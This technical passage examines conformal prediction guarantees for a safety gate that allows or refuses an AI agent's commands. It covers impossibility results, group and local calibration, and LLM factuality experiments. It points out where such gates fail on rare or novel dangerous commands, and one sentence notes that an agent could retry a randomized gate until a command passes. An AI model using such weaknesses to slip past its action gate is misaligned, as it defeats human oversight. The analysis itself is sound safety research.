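Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied such intervals for binary outcomes. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability of harm, P(H = 1 | x), with probability at least 1 − α for every Q. This guarantee averages over situations, so it is much weaker than what a gate needs for a single action.

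Even this can't be guaranteed. Suppose every command in one world has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, while in another world one command in 1,000 is certain to do harm and the rest are harmless. If no situation ever repeats and nothing in the description identifies the harmful commands, the two worlds produce the same kind of data. In the second world, an upper bound on a harmful command's chance of doing harm is correct only if it equals 100%. A method that has to work in both worlds can therefore give small bounds to nearly all commands in the first only if the resulting errors in the second stay within α.

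Barber turns this into a general lemma about any random number between 0 and 1 whose mean in each situation equals the true probability of harm there, and which is independent of the interval once the situation is known. When no single situation has positive probability, the interval must also contain each such number with probability at least 1 − α. The outcome, coded as 0 or 1, is one such number. An interval for the probability of harm must therefore also be a valid prediction interval for whether harm occurs, although in ordinary statistics it could be far narrower than a prediction interval.

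The lemma also gives a minimum length. If every command has the same probability of harm t, and t is at most one half, the expected length is at least t/(2α) for α between t and one half, and at least 1 − α/(2t) for α below t. For a harm bound, the length is the bound itself, which gives these minimum averages:

| α | Every command has a 0.1% risk | Every command has a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 10% |
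| 0.01 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 95% |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of calibration cases, so adding more would leave the table unchanged. Barber also constructs a method whose expected length approaches the minimum as data accumulate, provided that the probabilities can be learned from the data. The minimum therefore comes from the problem itself rather than from a loose proof.

The effect on a gate follows from the lemma. Suppose every command has a 0.1% risk, the gate's limit is 1%, and α is 0.01. Take a random number that equals v, slightly above 1%, with probability 0.001/v, and otherwise equals 0. Its mean is 0.1%, so the harm bound can be below this number with probability at most 0.01. That happens only when the number is v and the bound is below v, so at most 0.01 × v/0.001 of commands can have a bound below v. As v approaches 1%, this maximum approaches 10%. The gate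 therefore refuses at least 90% of commands, although each has only a tenth of the risk the limit allows.

The result is even worse if the harm bound must be correct in each situation, not just on average. Harm at x is certain under the altered distribution Q′ from the proof, so the only correct bound there is 100%. By the same steps, the bound under Q equals 100% with probability at least 1 − α for every action, however safe.

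The same limit applies to estimating the expected cost of an action. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider outcomes that lie between a and b and have a variance of at least σ² in every situation. A distribution-free interval for the expected outcome then has an average length of at least 2(1 − α)σ²/(b − a). If costs range from zero to $1,000,000 with a standard deviation of at least $100,000, this minimum is $19,000 at α = 0.05, regardless of the amount of data. If outcomes are unbounded, a theorem by Bahadur and Savage shows that the expected length is infinite even for the average outcome over all situations. The proof again adds a tiny probability of an extreme value that would almost never appear in the data.

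### What escapes the theorem

The proof requires that the calibration data are unlikely to contain some situation and that the guarantee holds even if this situation is an exception. Each way around the theorem removes one of these conditions.

If the same command comes up repeatedly in exactly the same machine state, a company can calibrate a separate threshold from those cases alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − α in each such situation. With α = 0.01, each situation needs at least 99 calibration cases of its own.

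Repetition also lets us bound the probability of harm. If none of 299 independent repeats causes harm, a standard binomial calculation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1%. But the average length of the intervals that Angelopoulos and colleagues construct shrinks only in proportion to √(K/n), where K is the number of distinct situations and n is the number of observations, so n must be far larger than K for the intervals to be short. A machine state described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion possible values.

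Computer states are discrete, so a single situation can have positive probability and the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but a similar limit holds for rare situations. Suppose a situation x has probability p under Q, and a second distribution differs from Q only in that x always leads to harm. The n calibration cases can reveal the difference only if x occurs among them, which has probability at most np. By the same reasoning as before, a gate with conditional coverage allows x with probability at most α + np. For 100,000 calibration cases and a situation that comes up once in a billion commands, this bound is α + 0.0001.

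Assumptions about how risk varies between situations remove the second condition. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression, in which the outcome is a linear function of the situation's features plus normal noise of constant variance. The textbook prediction interval then has coverage of exactly 1 − α in every situation, including ones that have never occurred, because the model assumes that the line estimated from other cases also applies at x. The guarantee no longer holds if the true relationship isn't linear.

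A weaker assumption is smoothness, where similar situations have similar outcome distributions, so cases near x provide information about x. Methods that rely on smoothness approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. Another option is to make no assumptions and guarantee coverage only for a limited family of groups chosen in advance, but that guarantee does not apply to each individual situation.

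A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to each possible distribution, including those with hidden exceptions. The resulting harm bound has to be correct only on average over these distributions, weighted by the prior, rather than for every one. The bound can therefore be small for a command that nobody has run before, if the prior assigns a low probability to that command being an exception.

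## How far do guarantees for named groups of situations go?

No method can guarantee coverage in every situation without assumptions, but a company can get a guarantee for each of a few groups it names beforehand, such as deletions, or commands on machines halfway through a migration. Good results on thousands of routine commands then can't make up for bad results on the unusual ones. This takes more data, because each group needs its own calibration cases.

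### One threshold per group

When no two groups overlap, the company can run the ordinary conformal method once per group. It sorts the calibration cases by group, computes a threshold from each group's scores, and judges a new command by its own group's threshold. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction. Old and new cases within a group are still exchangeable, so the ranking argument still applies and coverage is at least 1 − α in every group.

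Suppose the company in the server example calibrates the unusual commands, 90% of which do harm, separately at α = 0.01. If nothing in their descriptions distinguishes the harmful ones, a gate that allows a share q of the unusual commands has a miss rate of at least 0.9q for that group. Since 0.9q can't exceed 0.01, the gate allows at most about 1.1% of unusual commands, on average over calibration sets. The routine commands, with their 0.1% risk, can all still pass.

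The minimum of 99 calibration cases for α = 0.01 now applies to each group separately. A group that contains one in every 10,000 situations has 99 cases, on average, in a log of 990,000 commands. The actual number varies, so the company needs about 1.16 million commands for a 95% chance of getting at least 99 cases.

With exactly 99 cases, the threshold is the group's largest score. If scores are continuous, one such calibration has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of giving coverage below 99%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 cases.

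| Share of situations in the group | Commands for 99 cases on average | Commands for 299 cases on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 29,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 | 2.99 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 million | 299 million |

The company only has to establish the outcomes of the logged commands in the group, because only those affect the group's threshold. It could also stage deletions on test machines to reach 99 cases sooner, but the staged cases have to be exchangeable with the real ones. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, point out that with a small or moderate sample, dividing cases finely into groups may not give useful predictions.

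### Groups that overlap

A deletion on a database server during a migration belongs to three groups at once. Treating every combination of properties as its own group would prevent this overlap, but ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, and covering them would take at least 101,376 cases even if all combinations were equally common.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups directly. They start from another way to write conditional coverage. Coverage is exactly 1 − α in almost every situation if and only if

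E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. When f is never negative, it acts as a set of weights, and the equation means that average coverage is 1 − α after counting each situation in proportion to f(x).

No method can guarantee this for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class of functions. A constant f gives marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group G and 0 outside, dividing the equation by P(X ∈ G) gives coverage of 1 − α in that group. Lee and Ren show that most of the weaker guarantees in the literature have this form, including coverage in every sufficiently large group.

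The method replaces the single threshold q̂ with a threshold that depends on the situation:

1. Choose the features that may affect the threshold. With group indicators, it could be g(x) = β₀ + β₁ · [deletion] + β₂ · [migration], where each bracket is 1 if the command belongs to the group and 0 otherwise.
2. For a new situation x and a candidate outcome y, add the pair to the calibration cases and fit the coefficients by quantile regression. This minimises a loss that charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold, and α for each unit by which it is below.
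3. Include y in C(x) if its score is at most the fitted threshold at x. Repeat for each candidate outcome, which for a gate means two fits.

Minimizing the loss gives coverage for each group because each group has its own coefficient. A slight increase in β₁ raises the threshold for all deletions. This lowers the loss at rate 1 − α for every deletion with a score above its threshold and raises it at rate α for every other deletion. At the minimum, raising β₁ can't reduce the loss, so at most a share α of deletions have scores above their thresholds. The same holds for migrations and for all commands together. The fit includes the new case and treats it like the old ones, so by exchangeability its score is no more likely than theirs to be above its threshold.

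Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α in every group, however the groups overlap. Each group still needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, a fraction α of the group, including the new command, is less than one case, so no candidate outcome can end up above its threshold.

Gibbs and colleagues also show that if the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage in G is at most 1 − α + m/((n + 1)P(X ∈ G)), where m is the number of groups. With 20 groups and α = 0.01, this limit is above 100% when G has fewer than about 2,000 cases, so the theorem doesn't rule out a gate that refuses every command in the group.

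With this class of functions, the guarantee also holds under some changes in the mix of situations. If migrations become five times as common relative to everything else, the weights are f(x) = 1 + 4 · [migration]. This function combines a constant with a group indicator, so the guarantee still holds if each situation is as dangerous as before. It doesn't cover changes that no combination of the chosen features can express.

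Multivalid methods aim for correct coverage among cases that receive the same threshold, as well as within groups. In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) call the guarantee fully multivalid when it holds for groups and thresholds together. Checking coverage at each threshold would reveal, for example, a gate that misses too often wherever it sets a low threshold, even if coverage is right for deletions as a whole. Their simpler method for group coverage alone fits the quantile regression once, without adding the new case. It is faster, but Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that its coverage can be far too low even with samples that one might consider large.

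### When the company calibrates only once

The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues averages over calibration sets, while a harm bound needs the calibration data held fixed. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, proves a guarantee of the second kind for quantile regression fitted once on group indicators. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data D, the following holds for all m groups at once:

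P(Y ∉ C(X) | X ∈ G, D) ≤ α + c · [ √( αK / (n P(G)) ) + K / (n P(G)) ],

where K = m log n + log(3 log₂ n / δ) and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For fixed α and δ and large n, the shortfall in coverage is of order √(m log n / (n P(G))).

- n P(G) is the expected number of calibration cases in the group. Quadrupling it roughly halves the shortfall.
- m is the number of coefficients to fit. More coefficients let the threshold follow chance patterns in the data, so adding a group weakens the bound for all the others.
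- log n is the cost of a bound that holds for every threshold function the regression might produce.
- α appears under the root because rare misses vary less in number. The second term has no such factor, so it dominates when the group has few cases.

With 20 groups, α = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the log of 990,000 commands, K is about 283, so the second term is 2.9c for the group with 99 cases. If c were 1, the bound would be above 100% and guarantee nothing. For the bound to guarantee a miss rate below 2% in that group, the log would need about 111,000 cases there, or 1.1 billion commands in all. The true requirement may be far lower because this is a worst-case analysis, but the bound can't serve as a certificate for rare groups.

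The company needs far fewer calibration cases if it accepts larger prediction sets. It can set each group's threshold to the largest score among that group's calibration cases, and give a command that belongs to several groups the highest of their thresholds. With about 300 cases per group, the miss rate then stays below 2% in all 20 groups with 95% probability. But one surprising command can raise the threshold for its whole group.

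Quantile regression avoids such extreme thresholds, and Duchi shows that its accuracy is close to the best possible among methods designed to be neither above nor below the target. It is an open question whether a better correction exists for methods that only need to avoid falling below the target.

Duchi also compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 10,000 calibration images and a 90% coverage target. He measured coverage on slices that each held a fifth of the test images. Coverage was more uneven across slices with a single threshold than with either version of quantile regression. Fitting the regression once gave slightly less than 90% coverage overall, and refitting it for each candidate gave slightly more, but fitting once was roughly 8,000 times faster.

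Knowing each group's share of cases can make a single calibration more reliable. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, reweight the calibration cases to match these known shares. For a gate with 99.9% coverage on routine commands and 10% on the unusual 1%, their large-sample formula gives about 81% less variance in overall coverage between calibration sets. A log without outcomes is enough to learn the shares, but it contains no evidence about how often unusual commands do harm. And although overall coverage varies less, it still doesn't show that coverage on unusual commands is only 10%.

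### An experiment with language models

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the method of Gibbs and colleagues to answers from language models. For each question, a model generates several candidate answers, and a verifier scores them from 0 to 1, with lower scores for better answers. The system keeps every candidate that scores at or below a threshold. Coverage means that at least one of the kept answers is correct, so calibration uses the lowest score among a question's correct candidates.

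Ye and colleagues let the threshold depend on the difficulty of the question, and call the method conditional factuality control. They tested it in four settings:

- Synthetic data with known difficulty, using 10,000 calibration questions, 10,000 test questions and 50 candidates for each.
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The measure of difficulty was the mean verifier score, and the threshold was a quadratic function of it.
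- TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with up to 20 answers from the same model. The threshold depended on whether a question was in the hardest 7.5% by a measure that combined verifier scores with disagreement among the answers.
- Flickr8k, a set of photographs, with up to two captions each from Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and a quadratic threshold as for GSM8K.

The baselines included a single threshold for all questions and a learned threshold that also varied with difficulty but lacked the conformal correction. Worst-group coverage is the lowest coverage among ten difficulty bins for the synthetic data, five for GSM8K and Flickr8k, and two for TriviaQA. For the three real datasets, the last column gives results for the version that keeps every accepted answer, the version the coverage theorem applies to.

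| Data | Target | Single threshold, overall | Single threshold, worst group | Learned threshold, worst group | Conditional factuality control, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 90.4% | 56.4% | 86.1% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 69.5% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Flickr8k | 97% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 94.6% |

A single threshold came close to the overall coverage target on every dataset, but coverage for the worst group was well below it. Letting the threshold vary with difficulty removed most of this gap. On GSM8K, it also cut the average number of kept answers from 4.4 to 2.2.

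The remaining shortfalls may be partly chance, since the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to fall below the true value. If coverage were exactly 90% in all ten synthetic bins of 1,000 questions, the lowest estimate would average about 88.5%. If each of the five GSM8K bins had 130 problems and coverage were again exactly 90%, the lowest estimate would average about 87%. The theorem doesn't guarantee 90% in the GSM8K bins anyway, because a quadratic function of difficulty can't equal 1 throughout a bin and 0 outside it.

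Ye and colleagues credit the conformal correction for the improvement over the learned threshold. The synthetic results support this, with a gain of 4.4 points, but the gain on real data was at most 0.3 points, less than the variation between random splits. Nearly all of the improvement on real data therefore came from using difficulty rather than from the correction. A simpler baseline, which kept only one answer per problem, did as well on GSM8K, with 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst bin.

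A stricter variant raised worst-bin coverage on GSM8K to 88.5%. It has a certificate for a fixed calibration set, but the certificate applies to overall coverage, not coverage by group. The synthetic experiments also used δ = 0.90, which under the theorem means the certificate has to hold for only 10% of calibration sets.

### Dangers that no group describes

All of these guarantees depend on someone choosing the right groups before calibration. For example, on TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues also tried a threshold that varied only with disagreement among the answers. Even with the stricter variant, worst-group coverage was 53.2%, compared with 69.2% when the threshold used the features they chose and 49.3% with a single threshold. They could compare these options because they had already defined the hard group and had correct answers for it, which a company can't do for a danger it hasn't thought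 of.

A new kind of dangerous command has no group of its own, so it belongs only to broader groups, such as deletions. Coverage within those groups is still an average, so at α = 0.01 a kind of command that makes up 1% of deletions can be missed every time without violating the guarantee. If that kind of command never occurred during calibration, even the guarantee for deletions may fail, because the new deletions are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

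Guaranteeing coverage in each of two groups doesn't guarantee it where they overlap either. Suppose deletions and migrations each make up 10% of commands, and deletions during a migration make up 1%. A 1% miss rate in each group allows misses in that group equal to 0.1% of all commands. If the misses in both groups are all deletions during a migration, the miss rate there is 10%. The company could make deletions during a migration a separate group, but it would then need at least 99 cases of them, and the group's average could still hide a higher miss rate in a smaller group within it.

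These guarantees also apply to groups that one can recognise from the situation alone. The group of commands that the gate allows depends on the gate's decisions, which raises further problems.

### Can a few summaries replace the full situation?

Most of what matters about a situation may fit into one or two numbers. If both harm and the prediction set depend on the situation only through a summary V, then the coverage for each value of V is also the coverage in every situation with that value. Every new command also has a value of V, even if it belongs to a kind that nobody has named.

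Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) try this for image classification in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, using two summaries. One is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top class. The other is a trust score, which compares the distance to the nearest training example of any other class with the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. A low score means that similar examples mostly belong to a different class. Together, the two summaries are meant to identify images on which the classifier is confident but wrong.

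Kaur and colleagues use separate indicators for ranges of confidence and ranges of trust, and claim coverage for each combination of the two. Separate indicators don't guarantee this, just as coverage for deletions and for migrations doesn't guarantee coverage for both together. Their experiments instead use polynomials in confidence and trust, with a 90% target. The figures below are average distances from 90%, in percentage points, first across bins of confidence and trust and then across image classes.

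| Dataset | Bins, single threshold | Bins, with summaries | Classes, single threshold | Classes, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.35 | 4.37 | 7.23 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet-LT | 4.47 | 2.21 | 8.32 | 7.92 |
| Places365 | 5.78 | 4.38 | 4.99 | 4.98 |
| Places365-LT | 5.55 | 1.72 | 5.34 | 5.65 |

The method reduced the gap by 24% to 69% across the bins, which use the same two summaries as the threshold. It didn't target classes, and the gap across them hardly changed except on ImageNet, where the average set also grew from 4.3 classes to 22.4. So the two summaries capture some of the variation that matters, but much of the unevenness between classes remains.

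On 114 skin conditions, the method's coverage for the worst-covered skin type was 87%, compared with 86% for both a single threshold and separate calibration by skin type. The standard error was one point, so this doesn't show an improvement, but it is encouraging that the method did about as well without knowing anyone's skin type. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help where the trust score predicts the classifier's errors poorly.

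For a gate, the natural summaries are the model's estimate of harm and the distance to the nearest commands in the log. These would probably flag many of the unusual commands in the server example. The command to delete the old backups is harder to catch because it resembles a thousand harmless deletions. Its estimated harm is low and the log has many close matches, so both summaries would place it among the safest commands even if the directory holds the only copy of a customer database. A feature recording whether another copy exists would distinguish this deletion from the harmless ones, but someone has to think of that feature and give the gate a way to check it.

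## How far do guarantees for similar situations go?

If the gate can evaluate each command using the logged commands most similar to it, nobody has to define groups in advance. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, keeps the usual conformity scores but sets the threshold by giving more weight to calibration cases near the new situation. This requires a measure of distance between situations.

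The weights come from a kernel, a function H(x, x′) that is largest when two situations coincide and falls as they move apart. The simplest is a box kernel, which equals 1 within a distance h, called the bandwidth, and 0 beyond it. The local threshold q̂(x) is the smallest score for which the cases at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The new case also has a weight, and the method treats its score as infinite because nobody knows the true score yet.

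### A weighted threshold

Suppose the log has 40 commands. Twenty resemble the new command and have weight 1, and the other 20 have weight 0.1. The new command also has weight 1, so the total weight is 23. The three highest scores, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, come from similar commands, and the next highest, 0.30, comes from a dissimilar one.

| Score | Share at or below it, equal weights | Share at or below it, local weights |
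|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 37/41 = 90.2% | 19/23 = 82.6% |
| 0.40 | 38/41 = 92.7% | 20/23 = 87.0% |
| 0.85 | 39/41 = 95.1% | 21/23 = 91.3% |
| 0.90 | 40/41 = 97.6% | 22/23 = 95.7% |

At α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.30 with equal weights and 0.85 with local weights. The local threshold is higher because the two highest scores come from commands that resembled the new one and did harm, although the model had estimated their probabilities of harm at 0.10 and 0.15. If the model gives the new command a 0.20 probability of harm, "harm" scores 0.80. The gate with equal weights then leaves "harm" out of the set and allows the command, while the local gate includes "harm" and refuses the command.

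A narrower kernel makes the comparison more specific but leaves fewer cases to compare with. The threshold is finite only if the calibration cases together weigh at least (1 − α)/α times as much as the new case, which is 9 times at α = 0.1 and 99 times at α = 0.01. If they weigh less, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains both outcomes.

### Why simple local weights lose the average guarantee

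Local weights depend on where the new case falls, so the ranking argument behind marginal coverage no longer applies. Guan shows that coverage can then be far too high or far too low.

One of Guan's constructions is easy to adapt to a gate. Suppose 31% of commands are routine and always score 0. The other 69% are split equally among 20 unusual kinds, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each unusual kind resembles the routine commands but none of the other kinds. About 90% of an unusual command's neighbours are then routine, so at α = 0.1 the local threshold is close to 0 and the prediction sets miss almost every unusual command. As the log grows, overall coverage approaches 31% instead of 90%.

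Routine commands have too much influence here because they are neighbours of every case. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. Each calibration case's normalised weight, averaged over all the places where the new case might fall, should be 1. In the example, the average is about 2.3 for a routine case and 0.4 for an unusual one.

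Guan's remedy changes the level of the local quantile. The method treats each of the n + 1 cases in turn as the new one and finds the lowest level at which at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases have scores within their own local thresholds. In the example, the level rises from 90% to about 98.6%, and overall coverage returns to 90%.

### Drawing a random centre

Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, restore the guarantee without changing the level. Their randomly localized method has three steps:

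1. Draw a random centre near the new situation x, using the kernel as the probability distribution.
2. Weight every case, including the new one, by how likely it would have been to draw that same centre.
3. Compute the weighted threshold as before.

Once the centre is known, the new case is distributed like a draw from the population with these weights. Conformal prediction can correct for a known reweighting, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α for independent draws from any distribution.

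In the example, a routine command has 21 possible centres, itself and the 20 unusual kinds, each with probability 1/21. An unusual command has only two, itself and the routine commands, each with probability 1/2. Around an unusual centre, a routine case therefore weighs 1/21 and an unusual one 1/2, so routine cases have 46% of the weight instead of 90%. With a large log, coverage is 100% for routine commands and about 85.5% for unusual ones. This averages to the 90% target, but unusual commands are still below it.

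Because the centre is drawn at random each time, the gate could block a command and then allow the same command a minute later. An agent could retry until the command passed. To prevent this, the company would have to draw the centre once for each situation and keep it.

### From a neighbourhood to a single situation

The method also guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for each centre, averaged over calibration sets and over the situations for which that centre could have been drawn. Because this is an average over a neighbourhood, it can hide low coverage for a dangerous kind of command, just as the average for a named group can.

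For a fixed region B, such as all deletions of directories between one and two years old, there is a weaker guarantee. Baghershahi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHLCP*, restate Hore and Barber's result. For any distance r, coverage in B is at least

1 − α − [ P(the centre is more than r from X) + P(X is in B, within 2r of its edge) ] / P(X ∈ B).

The penalty arises because the centre drawn for a situation near the edge of B may have a neighbourhood that lies partly outside B. Suppose all features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B spans 0.2 of each feature's range, and centres fall within 0.001 of the situation. With one feature, 2% of B lies within 0.002 of its edge, so coverage at α = 0.1 is at least 88%. With ten features, 18% of B lies that close to an edge, and the guarantee falls to about 72%.

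As B shrinks towards a single situation x, all of it ends up near its edge and the guarantee disappears, as it must by the impossibility theorem. Extending the guarantee from the neighbourhood B to x itself requires assuming that the neighbours are informative about x.

Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, prove a finite-sample bound under assumptions of this kind:

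- Situations have a probability density of at least p everywhere, so no possible situation lies in an empty part of the space.
- In each situation, the score of the true outcome has a bounded density.
- The score distribution changes smoothly. Between situations x and x′, the probability of a score below any given value changes by at most L‖x − x′‖^ζ, with ζ between 0 and 1. A smaller ζ allows sharper changes.

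For a given centre, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, for every x within distance h of the centre, provided n is large enough:

| coverage at x − (1 − α) | ≤ c · [ h^ζ + √( log(4/δ) / (n p h^d) ) + log(4/δ) / (n p h^d) ].

The number of features is d, and c depends on the constants in the assumptions. The calibration data and the situation are both fixed, as a harm bound requires. If the set is {no harm}, the probability of harm at x is at most α plus the right-hand side.

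A narrower bandwidth reduces the first term, which is the error from using neighbours that differ from x. It also leaves fewer cases, so the other two terms, which are sampling errors, grow.

A yes-or-no outcome violates the density assumption because the score of the true outcome can take only two values in each situation. Adding a small random number to every score fixes this if the model's estimate and the true probability of harm both vary smoothly. The company could instead predict a continuous quantity, such as the amount of data lost.

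The bound is very loose as a certificate. For one evenly spread feature, a box kernel and δ = 0.05, the constants from the proof require about 31 million calibration cases in the neighbourhood to reduce the sampling error to one percentage point. Under the usual normal approximation, about 3,500 would be enough at 90% coverage. The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with n, h and d.

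### The cost of dimension

The best bandwidth makes the error from dissimilar neighbours about as large as the sampling error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, h^ζ = 1/√(n h^d) gives h = n^(−1/(2ζ + d)). The resulting error is of order

n^(−ζ/(2ζ + d)).

To halve it, one needs 2^(2 + d/ζ) times as much data.

| Features (d) | Data needed to halve the error, ζ = 1 | Data needed to halve the error, ζ = 1/2 |
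|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 64 times |
| 5 | 128 times | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 4.2 million times |
| 20 | 4.2 million times | 4.4 trillion times |

With ζ = 1 and d = 10, the factor of 4,096 is the product of 1,024 and 4. Halving the error from dissimilar neighbours requires halving the bandwidth, which shrinks the neighbourhood's volume by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Halving the sampling error requires four times as many cases inside that smaller neighbourhood.

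Conrad and colleagues checked the rate in simulations with one feature. On a logarithmic scale, the coverage error fell with slopes of −0.285, −0.320 and −0.325 for ζ = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, close to the predicted −0.250, −0.300 and −0.333.

A server log is a time series in which successive commands are rarely independent. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, obtain the same rate for a stationary series whose dependence fades quickly enough, plus a term for overlap in the data used to compute successive scores. They also prove that no method of learning the threshold from the scores can improve on this combined rate in the worst case. They measure error as the probability that exactly one of the two sets, estimated or ideal, contains the true outcome. The coverage error can be smaller because wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions partly cancel out.

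### Local, group and minimax calibration

Local weighting requires a distance, while the quantile-regression method for named groups requires someone to choose features. A newer alternative is minimax calibration, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, apply to both groups and individual situations. It searches for the prediction sets C that solve

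min over C, max over f, of E[ f(Z) · (1{Y ∉ C(X)} − α) − f(Z)² ],

where Z is whatever coverage should be conditional on. The inner maximisation finds the weights f that best expose a coverage error, and the outer one adjusts the sets to reduce it. If the class of weights is rich enough, the solution minimises the mean squared difference between the miss rate at Z and α. This is still an average. A value of 0.0001 could mean an error of one percentage point everywhere, or of ten points in 1% of situations and none elsewhere.

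Z can be something the company learns only afterwards, such as whether a deleted directory held the last copy. The method can then aim for coverage among last-copy deletions even though the gate can't recognise them. But if nothing in x distinguishes these deletions and they always do harm, the gate has to refuse nearly all similar deletions to reach that coverage.

Bao and colleagues report that their sets are more compact than those of existing methods on synthetic and real data, while conditional coverage stays robust. Their method can also reshape a set during calibration, for instance by tilting an ellipse that covers two related outcomes. A gate that predicts only "harm" or "no harm" would benefit less, because its sets have no shape to adjust.

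He and Yang compared local weighting with a single threshold, using a 90% coverage target. They ran each simulation 100 times, with 5,000 time steps per run, and tested on the last 1,000. They also used hourly data from a wind farm and a bike-sharing system, testing on the final 2,000 hours. They divided the feature space into three or four regions and measured coverage in each. The figures below are for one-step forecasts and the version of their method based on absolute errors.

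| Data | Single threshold, overall | Local weights, overall | Single threshold, worst region | Local weights, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 90.0% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| Noise that varies with two features | 89.8% | 90.1% | 70.6% | 89.6% |
| Nonlinear series with changing volatility | 90.0% | 89.3% | 54.7% | 85.3% |
| Wind power | 92.3% | 90.7% | 79.1% | 89.1% |
| Bike rentals | 90.3% | 89.8% | 80.7% | 88.4% |

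Local weighting made little difference where the noise was constant, but it removed most of the coverage shortfall elsewhere. In the second row, it also reduced the average interval width from 4.58 to 4.20. Coverage in the nonlinear series was still too low at both ends of the feature's range.

These are good results for local weighting, but the conditions were favourable because the weights used only one or two features and each region was a large part of the feature space. The experiments don't show how well the method would work with ten features, or at a single unusual point within a region.

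### Distances between commands

The smoothness assumption is more doubtful for a gate's situations than for wind speeds, because commands that are almost identical as text can carry very different risks. For example, a stray space can turn a command that deletes one old subfolder into one that deletes the whole backup directory. Suppose two such commands are 0.01 apart, on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1, and their risks are 0.1% and 90%. With ζ = 1, L must then be at least about 90. In the proof by Conrad and colleagues, the error from dissimilar neighbours is at most L(2h)^ζ, so keeping that limit below one percentage point requires a bandwidth h of about 0.00006. With ten evenly spread features, a neighbourhood that small would contain fewer than one command in 10³⁹.

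The company also has to choose how to measure the distance between commands. It could compare their text, the files they touch or the services that depend on those files, and it must decide how much each difference counts. If it chooses poorly, marginal coverage still holds as long as the choice didn't use the calibration outcomes, but coverage near x does not, because the neighbourhood then includes commands with different risks.

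Even with a good distance measure, a novel action has few neighbours. With ten evenly spread features, a neighbourhood that covers a fifth of each feature's range contains about one command in ten million. The log would have to hold about 970 million commands for that neighbourhood to contain 99 on average. In the previous section's log of 990,000 commands, a neighbourhood has to cover about 40% of every feature's range to contain 99 commands, and many of those would hardly count as similar.

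With a narrow box kernel, the threshold for a novel action is infinite, so the gate refuses it. This is safe but useless for an agent whose work is mostly new. Widening the bandwidth until there are enough neighbours lets more actions through, but the evidence for allowing them then comes from commands that may have little in common with them. The pointwise bound doesn't help here because it assumes a minimum density of cases everywhere.

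### Can a learned representation help?

A common reply is that the problem is easier than the number of recorded features suggests. Most features may be irrelevant to harm, or vary together, and a neural network could compress the situation into a few relevant numbers. If two numbers were enough instead of ten, halving the error would take 16 times the data rather than 4,096 times.

This can work only if situations with the same representation have nearly the same risk and the risk changes smoothly from one representation to the next. In He and Yang's method, the weights can depend on a few selected features while the forecast uses all the features. Their coverage result then holds conditional on the selected features, not on the full situation. They leave open how to learn a lower-dimensional structure that retains what conditional coverage needs, and how to account for errors in learning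 it.

Learned representations can also become too similar to tell cases apart. Baghershahi and colleagues study networks that predict properties of the nodes in a graph by repeatedly mixing information between neighbouring nodes. With enough mixing, the nodes' representations can become nearly identical. Every node in a region B then lies close to nodes outside it, so the penalty in the regional guarantee reaches its maximum and the guarantee is empty. Their method measures closeness using the graph's connections as well as the representations.

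Conrad and colleagues show that local weights add little if a learned score has the same 1 − α quantile in every situation, apart from the error in learning that score. The model then has to provide the information about x that would otherwise come from neighbours.

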